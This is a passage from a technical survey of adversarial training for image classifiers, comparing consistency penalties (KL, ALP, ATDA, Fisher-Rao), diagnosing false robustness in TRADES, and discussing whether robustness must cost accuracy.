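Each method multiplies its term by its own weight, so ALP's larger number does not mean a stronger penalty. The terms also respond differently when the logits change. Adding 5 to every perturbed logit gives (6, 7, 5) and leaves the probabilities and the KL divergence unchanged, but ALP's squared distance rises to 3² + 6² + 5² = 70 and ATDA's mean term rises to 4.67. Both of these terms can therefore penalise a difference that has no effect on the prediction.

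### Two images that swap predictions

ATDA's mean and covariance terms can also be zero when an attack has changed the predictions. Suppose a batch contains a cat picture with clean logits (3, 1, 0) and a dog picture with clean logits (1, 3, 0). If an attack swaps the two sets of logits, both predictions are wrong, but the batch has the same mean and covariance as before, so both terms are zero.

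The image-by-image terms detect the swap. The KL divergence is 1.459 for each pair, and the squared distance is 8.

| Case | KL | Reversed KL | Squared logit distance | ATDA mean and covariance terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) becomes (1, 2, 0) | 0.811 | 0.938 | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with 5 added to each perturbed logit | 0.811 | 0.938 | 70 | 4.67 |
| Two images swap predictions (per pair) | 1.459 | 1.459 | 8 | 0 |
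| Clean and perturbed logits are the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ATDA's margin loss, which *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* added for such cases, does increase with the swap. With the class centres fixed at the clean logits, the perturbed cat picture is at distance 4 from the cat centre and 0 from the dog centre. For this pair of classes, the perturbed picture adds softplus(4) ≈ 4.02 to the loss, while the clean picture adds about 0.02.

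The centres move during training, so if the swap persisted, both would drift towards (2, 2, 0) and every image would contribute only 0.69. ATDA would still penalise the swap because the label loss on perturbed images would remain large, but that penalty comes from the labels, not from aligning the two domains.

### Small perturbations

For a small perturbation δ, the logits change almost linearly:

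z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the slope of every logit with respect to every pixel value. Writing u = Jδ for the changes in the logits, ALP's penalty is approximately

‖Jδ‖² = Σ_i u_i²

For the KL divergence, substituting the softmax formula gives an expression that is exact for any change u:

KL = ln( Σ_i p_i exp(u_i) ) − Σ_i p_i u_i

When u is small, the linear terms cancel and the leading term is

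KL ≈ ½ [ Σ_i p_i u_i² − (Σ_i p_i u_i)² ] = ½ δᵀJᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )Jδ

where diag(p) is a matrix with the clean probabilities on its diagonal. The part in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by those probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't alter a variance, which explains why it had no effect above. The matrix Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J is the Hessian H whose top eigenvector VAT looks for.

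In the cat example, u = (−2, 1, 0) and the approximation gives 0.507, well below the exact 0.811. For a change one tenth as large, it gives 0.0051 and the exact figure is 0.0054. Reversing the KL divergence leaves the leading term the same, so the direction of the divergence matters only for larger changes.

### Why the KL term fades when the network is confident

With two classes, the formula takes the same form as VAT's approximation for logistic regression:

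KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) g²

where p is the probability of the predicted class and g is the change in the gap between the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as p approaches 1. The same happens with more classes, because every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ approaches zero.

Suppose a perturbation narrows the gap between the two logits by 1. The exact KL divergence is 0.120 if p was 0.50, 0.059 if p was 0.90, 0.0070 if p was 0.99 and 0.0007 if p was 0.999. If each logit moves by half that amount, ALP's squared distance is 0.5 in every case. ALP therefore still penalises changes in confident predictions for which the KL term is negligible.

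The KL term becomes large again if the perturbation changes the predicted class. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.5 and the squared distance is 42. So the KL term penalises successful attacks but penalises small losses of confidence very little.

The KL and ALP penalties can also push the size of the logits in opposite directions. Suppose the clean cat and dog logits are 1.1 and −1.1, and a perturbation narrows the gap from 2.2 to 1.2. Tripling every logit, which doesn't in itself make the network more robust, reduces the KL divergence from 0.058 to 0.022 but raises ALP's squared distance from 0.5 to 4.5. If the perturbation instead reverses the prediction, changing the gap from 2.2 to −0.8, tripling the logits raises the KL divergence from 0.77 to 2.47. A KL penalty therefore favours larger logits on images that withstand the attack and smaller ones on images that don't,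 while ALP always favours smaller logits.

### Consistent mistakes

A network that gives a cat picture the logits (1, 3, 0) both before and after the attack misclassifies it both times. The KL divergence and squared distance between the two outputs are still zero, and so are ATDA's mean and covariance terms. Only the terms that use the correct label can penalise this mistake.

A strong consistency term can even make the total loss rise when only the clean prediction is corrected. With TRADES, the cat picture starts with a label loss of 2.17 and a KL divergence of zero. If the clean logits change to (3, 1, 0) while the perturbed ones stay at (1, 3, 0), the label loss falls to 0.17 but the KL divergence rises to 1.459. The total loss then falls from 2.17 to 1.63 with β = 1, but rises to 8.92 with β = 6.

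Correcting both predictions would reduce the total to 0.17 at either value of β, so the total is still lowest when both are correct. But training changes the network's parameters gradually, and the network may learn to classify the clean image well before it can also classify the perturbed one. A large β gives this intermediate stage a high loss. ALP has the same difficulty in principle, but its label loss on x' also pushes the perturbed prediction towards the correct class.

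### ALP against VAT on MNIST

While designing ALP, Kannan and colleagues compared it with VAT on MNIST. VAT did better than ordinary PGD training, but ALP consistently beat VAT at several settings, and also beat a version of VAT with the direction of the KL divergence reversed. They give no accuracies for VAT. In their main MNIST test, ALP scored 96.4% under PGD attack, compared with 93.2% for mixed PGD training.

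They suggest two possible explanations. One is that the KL divergence has saturating gradients, which can become too small to train the network effectively. Its gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is the perturbed probabilities minus the clean ones. If the clean logits are (10, 0) and the perturbed logits are (5, 0), both cat probabilities are above 0.99, so the gradient on the perturbed cat logit has a magnitude of only about 0.007, compared with 10 for the squared distance.

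Their other explanation is that the KL divergence does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, whereas ALP encourages both versions of an image to have the same average logit. They acknowledge that this average carries no information about the prediction, but think it may affect training. That is possible, but it does not explain why the trained network would be more robust.

Saturation is the better explanation mathematically, but the trial provides little evidence that it matters. The trial used only MNIST, where the default PGD attack greatly overestimated the robustness of some networks. ALP's smaller logits may have helped it against such an attack. Summers and Dinneen's variant, which compares probabilities and limits logit size separately, did slightly better than ALP under a similarly short attack, so comparing logits directly is not always better.

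### Splitting the KL divergence in two

The choice between probabilities and logits is less sharp than it seems, because the KL divergence itself contains a squared logit error. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that it has the same gradients as

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (Δ_jk − Δ'_jk)² − Σ_i p_i ln p'_i

Here Δ_jk = z_j − z_k is the gap between two clean logits, and Δ'_jk is the same gap on the perturbed image. In the squared error, training treats the weights p_j p_k and the perturbed gaps as constants, so the gradient reaches only the clean logits. The second term is a cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as soft labels. Training treats these labels as constants, so the gradient reaches only the perturbed logits.

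In the cat example, the clean gaps between cat and dog, cat and frog, and dog and frog are 2, 3 and 1. The perturbed gaps are −1, 1 and 2. The squared differences are 9, 4 and 1, and the weights are 0.096, 0.035 and 0.005. Since the double sum counts every pair of classes twice, the weighted error is

½ (0.096 × 9 + 0.035 × 4 + 0.005 × 1) ≈ 0.507

This is the small-perturbation approximation from above. The cross-entropy is 1.335. The two terms do not add up to the KL divergence of 0.811 because the proof applies only to their gradients.

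TRADES applies gradients with respect to both the perturbed and the clean logits. The gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is (−0.60, 0.55, 0.05), so training raises the perturbed cat logit and lowers the perturbed dog logit. The gradient with respect to the clean logits is (0.36, −0.29, −0.07), so training lowers the clean cat logit and raises the clean dog logit. VAT holds the clean output fixed, so it applies only the first gradient, which comes from the cross-entropy part.

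Cui and colleagues changed the loss so that the squared error also acts on the perturbed logits, and replaced the weights for each image with averages over all images of its correct class. When the network misclassifies a cat picture as a dog, the original weights emphasise comparisons with "dog", whereas the class averages emphasise comparisons with "cat", provided that the network recognises most cat pictures.

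The class averages produced most of the improvement. Cui and colleagues started from an improved version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights, and trained a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 30.29% with the KL divergence and 30.20% with the equivalent split version. Letting the squared error act on both sides raised accuracy to 30.42%, and adding the class averages raised it to 31.91%.

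The effect on clean accuracy is less clear. The original network scored 62.87%, but the paper gives both 65.76% and 63.40% for the improved loss, with the same AutoAttack result. Clean accuracy also depended heavily on temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax when computing the class averages. A higher temperature makes those averages more even. Clean accuracy was 65.76% at a temperature of 4 and 59.99% at 1, while accuracy under AutoAttack changed by about half a point.

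The advantage under AutoAttack was also smaller with more training data. With 50 million generated images, training with the new loss gave 39.18% on CIFAR-100, only 0.35 points more than with the KL divergence. With 20 million on CIFAR-10, it gave 67.75%, a gain of 0.44 points. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with a smoother weighting and tested it on models that handle both images and text.

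### Bregman divergences and the role of entropy

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a convex function ψ:

D_ψ(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ∇ψ(q)·(p − q)

This is the height of ψ at p above a flat surface that touches ψ at q. If ψ is the negative entropy, Σ_i p_i ln p_i, this height is the KL divergence. If ψ is Σ_i p_i², it is the squared distance between the probabilities, which is 0.665 in the cat example. Unlike ALP's squared distance between logits, this distance does not change when every perturbed logit rises by 5, and it never exceeds 2.

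Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, used this family to look for penalties that are easier to minimise. They proved that if the output on an intermediate image lies on a straight line between the clean and perturbed outputs, the KL divergence between the clean and intermediate outputs plus that between the intermediate and perturbed outputs is no more than the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. Their method, FAIT, takes the intermediate image from the second of the ten PGD steps and penalises the two smaller differences.

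They also proposed rewarding entropy, which makes the clean predictions less confident. They showed that, among two-class networks that make the same decisions, the KL term is smaller when the entropy is higher. Suppose an attack lowers the cat probability from 0.90 to 0.10 in one network and from 0.70 to 0.30 in another. The attack succeeds on both, but the KL divergence is 1.76 in the first and 0.34 in the second. A lower penalty therefore doesn't prove that a network is more robust, and the argument for rewarding entropy depends on experiments.

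The table shows Wu and colleagues' results with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The weight multiplies the consistency term, as β does in TRADES. Wu and colleagues took the squared-error version from earlier work by Pang and colleagues.

| Consistency term | Weight | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (TRADES) | 3 | 83.62 | 46.92 |
| KL divergence (TRADES) | 9 | 79.42 | 48.53 |
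| Squared error of probabilities | 4 | 83.94 | 49.04 |
| FAIT | 12 | 80.31 | 49.41 |
| KL divergence with entropy reward | 21 | 81.23 | 49.04 |
| FAIT with entropy reward | 30 | 81.40 | 49.49 |

TRADES achieved its best AutoAttack score with a weight of 9. The squared error was slightly more robust than this TRADES network and had 4.5 points more clean accuracy. At a similar clean accuracy, it was about two points more robust than TRADES.

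This result also casts doubt on saturation as a general explanation for the weaknesses of KL. The squared error of probabilities shrinks even faster than the KL divergence as the network becomes confident. If p is 0.99 and the logit gap narrows by 1, the squared error is only 0.0006, compared with 0.0070 for the KL divergence. Saturation may be useful if it keeps training from focusing on predictions that are already safe.

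The entropy reward gave a smaller gain in robust accuracy, and only with a much larger weight on the KL term. At a weight of 3, it reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.92% to 44.22%, although clean accuracy rose. The benefit at high weights fits Carmon and colleagues' finding that minimising entropy damaged robustness, but the result at low weights shows that less confident predictions do not always help.

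### The Fisher–Rao distance

Picot and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance, which treats the possible predictions as points on a curved surface. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so every prediction corresponds to a point on a sphere. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between two such vectors:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σ_i √(p_i q_i) )

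The Fisher–Rao distance is 1.315 in the cat example. Half its square is 0.864, which lies between the KL divergences in the two directions. The distance is symmetric and never exceeds π, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. But for small changes, KL ≈ ½d², so the two penalties behave alike. In logistic regression, the Fisher–Rao penalty also shrinks as predictions become more confident.

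The method, FIRE, trains the network on the clean label loss plus the squared distance. Picot and colleagues first compared it with TRADES on the same WRN-34-10 network, with mostly the same training settings, and averaged the results over five runs. On CIFAR-10, FIRE scored 85.98% on clean images and 51.45% under AutoAttack, against 85.84% and 50.47% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, FIRE scored 61.03% and 26.42%, against 59.62% and 25.89% for TRADES. The difference on MNIST was within the variation between runs.

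For small changes, FIRE's penalty was about four times as strong as TRADES's. Picot and colleagues chose a weight of 12 for FIRE using CIFAR-10 but kept the original weight of 6 for TRADES, and d² is about twice the KL divergence in that range. Training settings also mattered at least as much as the distance. In a second comparison, TRADES scored 52.12% under AutoAttack and FIRE scored 51.45%, though TRADES's clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower. The experiment therefore shows only that the Fisher–Rao distance can work about as well as the KL divergence, not that it makes networks more robust.

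### Using Fisher geometry in the attack

Information geometry can also determine how training chooses x'. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, start from the approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probabilities change with the input. It equals Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J, the same matrix as VAT's Hessian. The SCP method therefore searches for the same direction as VAT does, which is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue.

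SCP calculates this direction from a much smaller matrix, with one row and one column per class (10 × 10 for CIFAR-10), instead of using power iteration. It then moves every pixel value by ε according to the sign of the eigenvector. SCP still needs a gradient for each class, so finding the perturbation on CIFAR-10 takes about as many backward passes as ten PGD steps.

SCP searches for perturbations as VAT does, but it has no consistency term and trains on label losses for the clean and perturbed images. A simpler variant, SPP, uses PGD to maximise the sum of the label loss and the KL divergence, and then trains on the same label losses.

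With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SCP scored 82.69% on clean images and 70.47% under AutoAttack, SPP scored 81.90% and 70.15%, and TRADES scored 80.72% and 64.93%. These robust accuracies look unusually high because Wei and colleagues tested with an L2 budget of 0.5 but trained with a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, which allows an L2 change more than three times as large.

The results are therefore not comparable with L∞ results at 8/255, and they do not show whether SCP suffers from catastrophic overfitting. SCP moves from the clean image to the edge of the training budget in a single step, so PGD at the full L∞ budget would test this better. As with VAT, the step can strengthen a correct prediction as easily as weaken it.

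Wei and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of F on CIFAR-10, where a low value means that small perturbations barely change the probabilities. The median was 0.029 for SCP, 0.144 for PGD training and 0.301 for TRADES. They take this as evidence that SCP flattens the network's most sensitive direction. But F contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, so confident predictions also lower the eigenvalue. TRADES makes less confident predictions on clean inputs, which may partly explain why it had the highest median even though it is the only one of the three that trains on the KL divergence.

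## False robustness in TRADES and how to detect it

The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released was only slightly less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, but the gap is much larger for some other TRADES networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images. One seed gave 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another gave 28.7% and 10.4%.

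Anyone who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have kept the one with half the robustness. The same mistake can happen within a single training run, because researchers often save several versions of a network and keep the one that does best under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still selects networks with PGD-10, although it then checks them with AutoAttack.

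### How often it happens

Li and colleagues counted a run as falsely robust if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack. PGD uses more information about the network, so it should normally find more adversarial examples. But Square Attack can find more even on networks that nobody suspects of serious masking. According to *Square Attack*, the attack beat AutoAttack's white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in one evaluation. The 8-point threshold avoids counting small reversals but misses milder masking.

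With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256, false robustness occurred in all 10 CIFAR-100 runs at β = 1, 7 of 10 at β = 3 and none of those at β = 6. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more classes also made it more likely. On CIFAR-10, it occurred in 1 of 6 runs at β = 1.

The absence of failures in ten runs at β = 6, the usual setting, is reassuring but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Networks trained by other groups provide better evidence. Teymourian and colleagues trained TRADES at β = 6 as a baseline for SORA, alongside plain PGD training and NuAT, a one-step method that also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Each cell shows average accuracy under PGD-10, then under AutoAttack.

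| Dataset and network | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | NuAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 50.60 → 46.15 | 50.88 → 46.50 | 50.28 → 45.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.99 → 46.46 | 50.66 → 46.42 | 35.53 → 18.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 51.89 → 47.17 | 52.14 → 47.77 | 29.37 → 7.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.61 → 22.93 | 28.16 → 22.79 | 27.84 → 22.19 |

TRADES lost about as much accuracy as plain PGD training in every row, so there is no sign of false robustness in TRADES. NuAT lost 22 points on WideResNet-28. On ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Catastrophic overfitting probably contributed, because NuAT trains with a single attack step. But PGD-10 accuracy usually falls to nearly zero when that happens, and here it stayed around 30%, which could easily be mistaken for modest robustness.

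*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also found little masking in TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of TRADES fell from 53.85% under 40 PGD steps to 51.91% under a stronger combination of attacks. Masking was more noticeable when the training attack maximised the margin between logits, especially in plain adversarial training. Updating the weights with the TRADES loss reduced this masking. TRADES is therefore not always more prone to masking than plain adversarial training.

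### Why the training loss can miss it

In TRADES, the attack looks for a perturbation that increases the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs, and the training update reduces that same divergence. The correct label is used only in the loss on the clean output. Li and colleagues think this lets the network reduce the divergence by making the attack fail, without making its predictions stable.

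Suppose a two-class network gives a clean cat picture a cat probability of 0.90. PGD finds a perturbed version with a probability of 0.88, but another version within the perturbation budget has a probability of 0.20. The divergence is 0.002 for the first and 1.15 for the second. With β = 1, the total loss used in training is 0.11 when the true worst case is 1.25, so training does little to change the network.

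Plain adversarial training can also miss the worst case, but its attack is always designed to make the correct class less likely. The TRADES attack can make a correct prediction more confident, so training could reduce the loss by changing the network so that the attack finds harmless perturbations.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. When they made the attack use the correct label, the false robustness disappeared, although clean accuracy fell. Perturbing the network's weights during training, a common addition to TRADES, did not help.

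A low β probably makes the problem worse because the clean label loss then dominates. In these experiments, real robustness usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, while making adversarial examples harder for a ten-step attack to find may lower it much less. But this doesn't explain why two seeds with the same β can end so differently.

Using the correct label in the attack does not always prevent masking either. ALP's attack uses labels, but the ALP network that Mosbach and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet with a label loss only on clean images, as in TRADES, still had almost no robustness. The same design worked on MNIST, so leaving out the label loss on perturbed images can allow masking but does not always cause it.

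### Two warning signs during training

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the attack could have raised the loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced it to check whether the inner search of the min-max objective had finished. For a perturbed image x' with loss gradient g,

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x' − x)·g

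The first term is the largest increase in loss from the clean image that the slope g would allow within the budget. The second is the part of that increase that the current perturbation already achieves. Suppose an image has two pixel values, with g = (3, −1) and ε = 0.1. The best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which gives a FOSC of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If PGD stops at (0.1, 0.1), FOSC is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because moving the second pixel value to the other end of its range would raise the loss by about 0.2.

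Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD-10 and sorted the perturbed test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, so FOSC tracked the strength of the attack. It also distinguished more robust training settings from less robust ones when their loss distributions were almost the same.

The other diagnostic, step-wise gradient similarity, measures how closely the gradients at different steps of one PGD attack agree in direction. It is near 1 when the direction barely changes between steps and low when the attack is crossing an uneven loss surface. Li and colleagues took this measure from *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021). In falsely robust TRADES runs, FOSC was high and gradient similarity was low, as we would expect if PGD were getting stuck before it reached the worst perturbation.

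A good score on either measure doesn't prove that a network is robust. FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a network that rounds its inputs would get a perfect score while remaining vulnerable. Gradient similarity can also be misleading. Durgule trained small Fashion-MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 and recorded attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images for each network. Gradient similarity was about the same in networks with very different robust accuracies, and the number of attack steps needed to change the prediction distinguished the networks better. A bad score on either measure is a reason to investigate, but a network with a good score still needs to be tested with a stronger attack.

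### Recovery and added noise

Some of Li and colleagues' unstable runs recovered during training, and the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under the stronger attacks closed. A falsely robust network can therefore recover with further training, so its measured robustness depends on when training stops.

Based on these recoveries, Li and colleagues propose monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC exceeds a threshold. This probably helps because the network can no longer rely on a distorted loss surface around the exact training images. They also recommend adjusting the settings or retraining when the problem appears, which may be easier for someone already using β = 6.

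Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian noise combined with label smoothing only appeared to make networks more robust, so the use of noise needs checking too. A smaller gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy means the network is more robust only if AutoAttack accuracy has risen. If the gap shrank only because PGD accuracy fell, PGD now gives a better estimate of robustness, but the network is no more robust than before.

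The main uncertainty is how widely the findings apply. Li and colleagues tested only a few datasets and network designs, and nobody appears to have repeated their experiments at low β. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with automated robustness tests, cites their explanation and diagnostics without replicating their experiments. The baselines at β = 6 are consistent with their results but cannot confirm how often training fails at β = 1.

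### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weaknesses that average accuracy can hide. They borrow the idea of a canary from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual examples in the training data and check how the trained model treats them. The audit runs as follows:

1. Train a reference network on the original data.
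2. For each training image, compute the gap m between the logit of the correct class and that of the strongest wrong class. Then compute m − ε · ‖∇m‖₁, which estimates the smallest gap an attacker could leave. If m is 2, ‖∇m‖₁ is 100 and ε is 8/255, the result is about −1.1, so the attacker should be able to change the prediction.
3. Take the 1% of images with the lowest scores and replace their labels with the strongest wrong class. The images themselves stay the same. These are the canaries.
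4. Train a new network on the altered data, using the defence under audit.
5. Find the canaries to which this network gives the planted label. Use targeted PGD-20 to try to restore the original label, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 canaries. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack causes the network to misclassify.

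| Training | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | Ordinary attack success (%) | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals weaknesses that standard tests miss, since attacks on canaries succeed much more often than attacks on ordinary images. But they chose the canaries because they were easy to attack, and their control experiment shows how much that matters. For plain adversarial training, they matched each canary with an image of the same class and a similar score, and left its label unchanged. The network still gave 23.8% of these controls the strongest wrong label, and PGD restored the correct label for 99.16% of those. Recovery was therefore even easier without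 a planted label, while planting changed how often the network started from the wrong answer.

TRADES's lower recovery rate is also weak evidence that it is safer, because most of the difference between TRADES and plain adversarial training disappears when the rate is calculated over all canaries. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all canaries that the network learned and PGD then recovered, which is 61% for plain adversarial training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES.

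A likely reason is that TRADES memorises planted labels more firmly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that TRADES could fit completely random labels, but plain PGD training failed to converge on them. In a separate experiment with plain adversarial training, Jung and Szyller increased the copies of each canary from one to ten. The share learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and the share of those recovered fell from 65.6% to 35.9%. A low recovery rate can therefore mean that the network has learned a wrong label very well.

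The audit gave similar results across three training seeds, with recovery rates of 61% to 66% for TRADES. The ranking of the defences was less stable. On an EfficientNet, PGD recovered 99% of the canaries that TRADES had learned, a higher rate than for either of the other methods.

The audit does not test for the false robustness that Li and colleagues found. It used β = 6, where they saw no failures, and its only attack was PGD. A network that masks its gradients could make PGD fail on the canaries as well, and would then look better in the audit. The audit is more useful for finding fragile images once other attacks have ruled out gradient masking.

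### Checks that would have caught the failures

- Compare PGD with Square Attack. Much lower accuracy under Square Attack gave away the unstable TRADES runs, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing.
- Try more PGD steps, different step sizes and many restarts, as Mosbach and colleagues advise, and include untargeted attacks. More steps were enough to break the released ALP network.
- Test one-step methods with PGD as well as FGSM. This exposes catastrophic overfitting, including ATDA's failure at 8/255.
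- Increase the perturbation budget and check that accuracy keeps falling, as *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) does. This check would have raised doubts about Hou and colleagues' results.
- Plot the loss around some test images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found an extremely spiky surface that would have cast doubt on that defence's original results.
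- Train with several seeds, run AutoAttack on every network and report the spread. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to this variation. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the standard deviation across MNIST networks was 0.057% for accuracy but over 20% for robustness that a proof could guarantee.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, especially if it uses randomness. Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a randomised CIFAR-10 defence that scored 90.8% under the full AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack adapted to it.

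## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust networks usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. In TRADES, for example, raising β improved robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy at nearly every step. On some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, though this may not be true of photographs. Even when such a classifier exists, current training methods may fail to find it. For photographs, the evidence points mostly to training methods and limited data as the cause.

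### A distribution that forces a trade-off

The striped example behind TRADES proves that a trade-off can exist, but only with a perturbation large enough to change an input's true class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a less artificial case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time.
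- Many weak features, d in total. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy should therefore rely on the weak features.

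An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature's magnitude falls from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign is as reliable as before.

The trade-off applies to every classifier, however it combines the features. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these. When the two kinds of feature disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. Now the attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and shifts the weak ones. The result looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, which is now a mistake.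 Inputs whose strong feature is right make up 95% of the data, and the classifier gets at most 20% of them right under attack, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. The remaining 5% don't raise this limit, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong label.

In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

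With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points here. More data would not reduce that loss, since the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

### Does this describe photographs?

The argument holds only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.06, the classifier that averages the weak features still scores 97.7% under attack, so giving up standard accuracy could gain little robustness.

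The construction requires a shifted input to be statistically identical to a clean input from the other class. The shift achieves this because the noise in each weak feature is independent of the rest. Pixels in a photograph, however, depend heavily on each other. A budget of 8/255 might well exceed the average brightness difference between cats and dogs at any one pixel, but a cat picture shifted by 8/255 does not look like a typical dog picture.

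Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the appeal to human vision. They point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may get some of their accuracy from such features and lose it when robust training stops them from using those features. This claim is weaker than the theorem but more plausible.

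Their evidence from real images comes from linear classifiers on MNIST. An ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. Adding weakly correlated pixels to ordinary training raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in the construction. But linear classifiers are very limited, and deep networks can achieve both good clean accuracy and good robustness on MNIST.

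### The distance between classes

If a small perturbation could turn a typical cat picture into a typical dog picture, some cat and dog pictures in a large dataset should be very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

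| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

(For SVHN, the training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, a duplicated image with conflicting labels and a very noisy one. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.)

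Every distance between classes is more than 2ε, so no perturbed image can be within ε of examples from two classes. The margin shrinks as ε grows. At the 12/255 that Kannan and colleagues used on SVHN, 2ε is 0.094, which leaves almost no margin.

Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness to perturbations of size up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, a clean cat picture is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.031, it is still at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

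The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap because its normal distributions are unbounded, so any combination of weak features can occur in either class. On this basis, Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

### Overlapping classes

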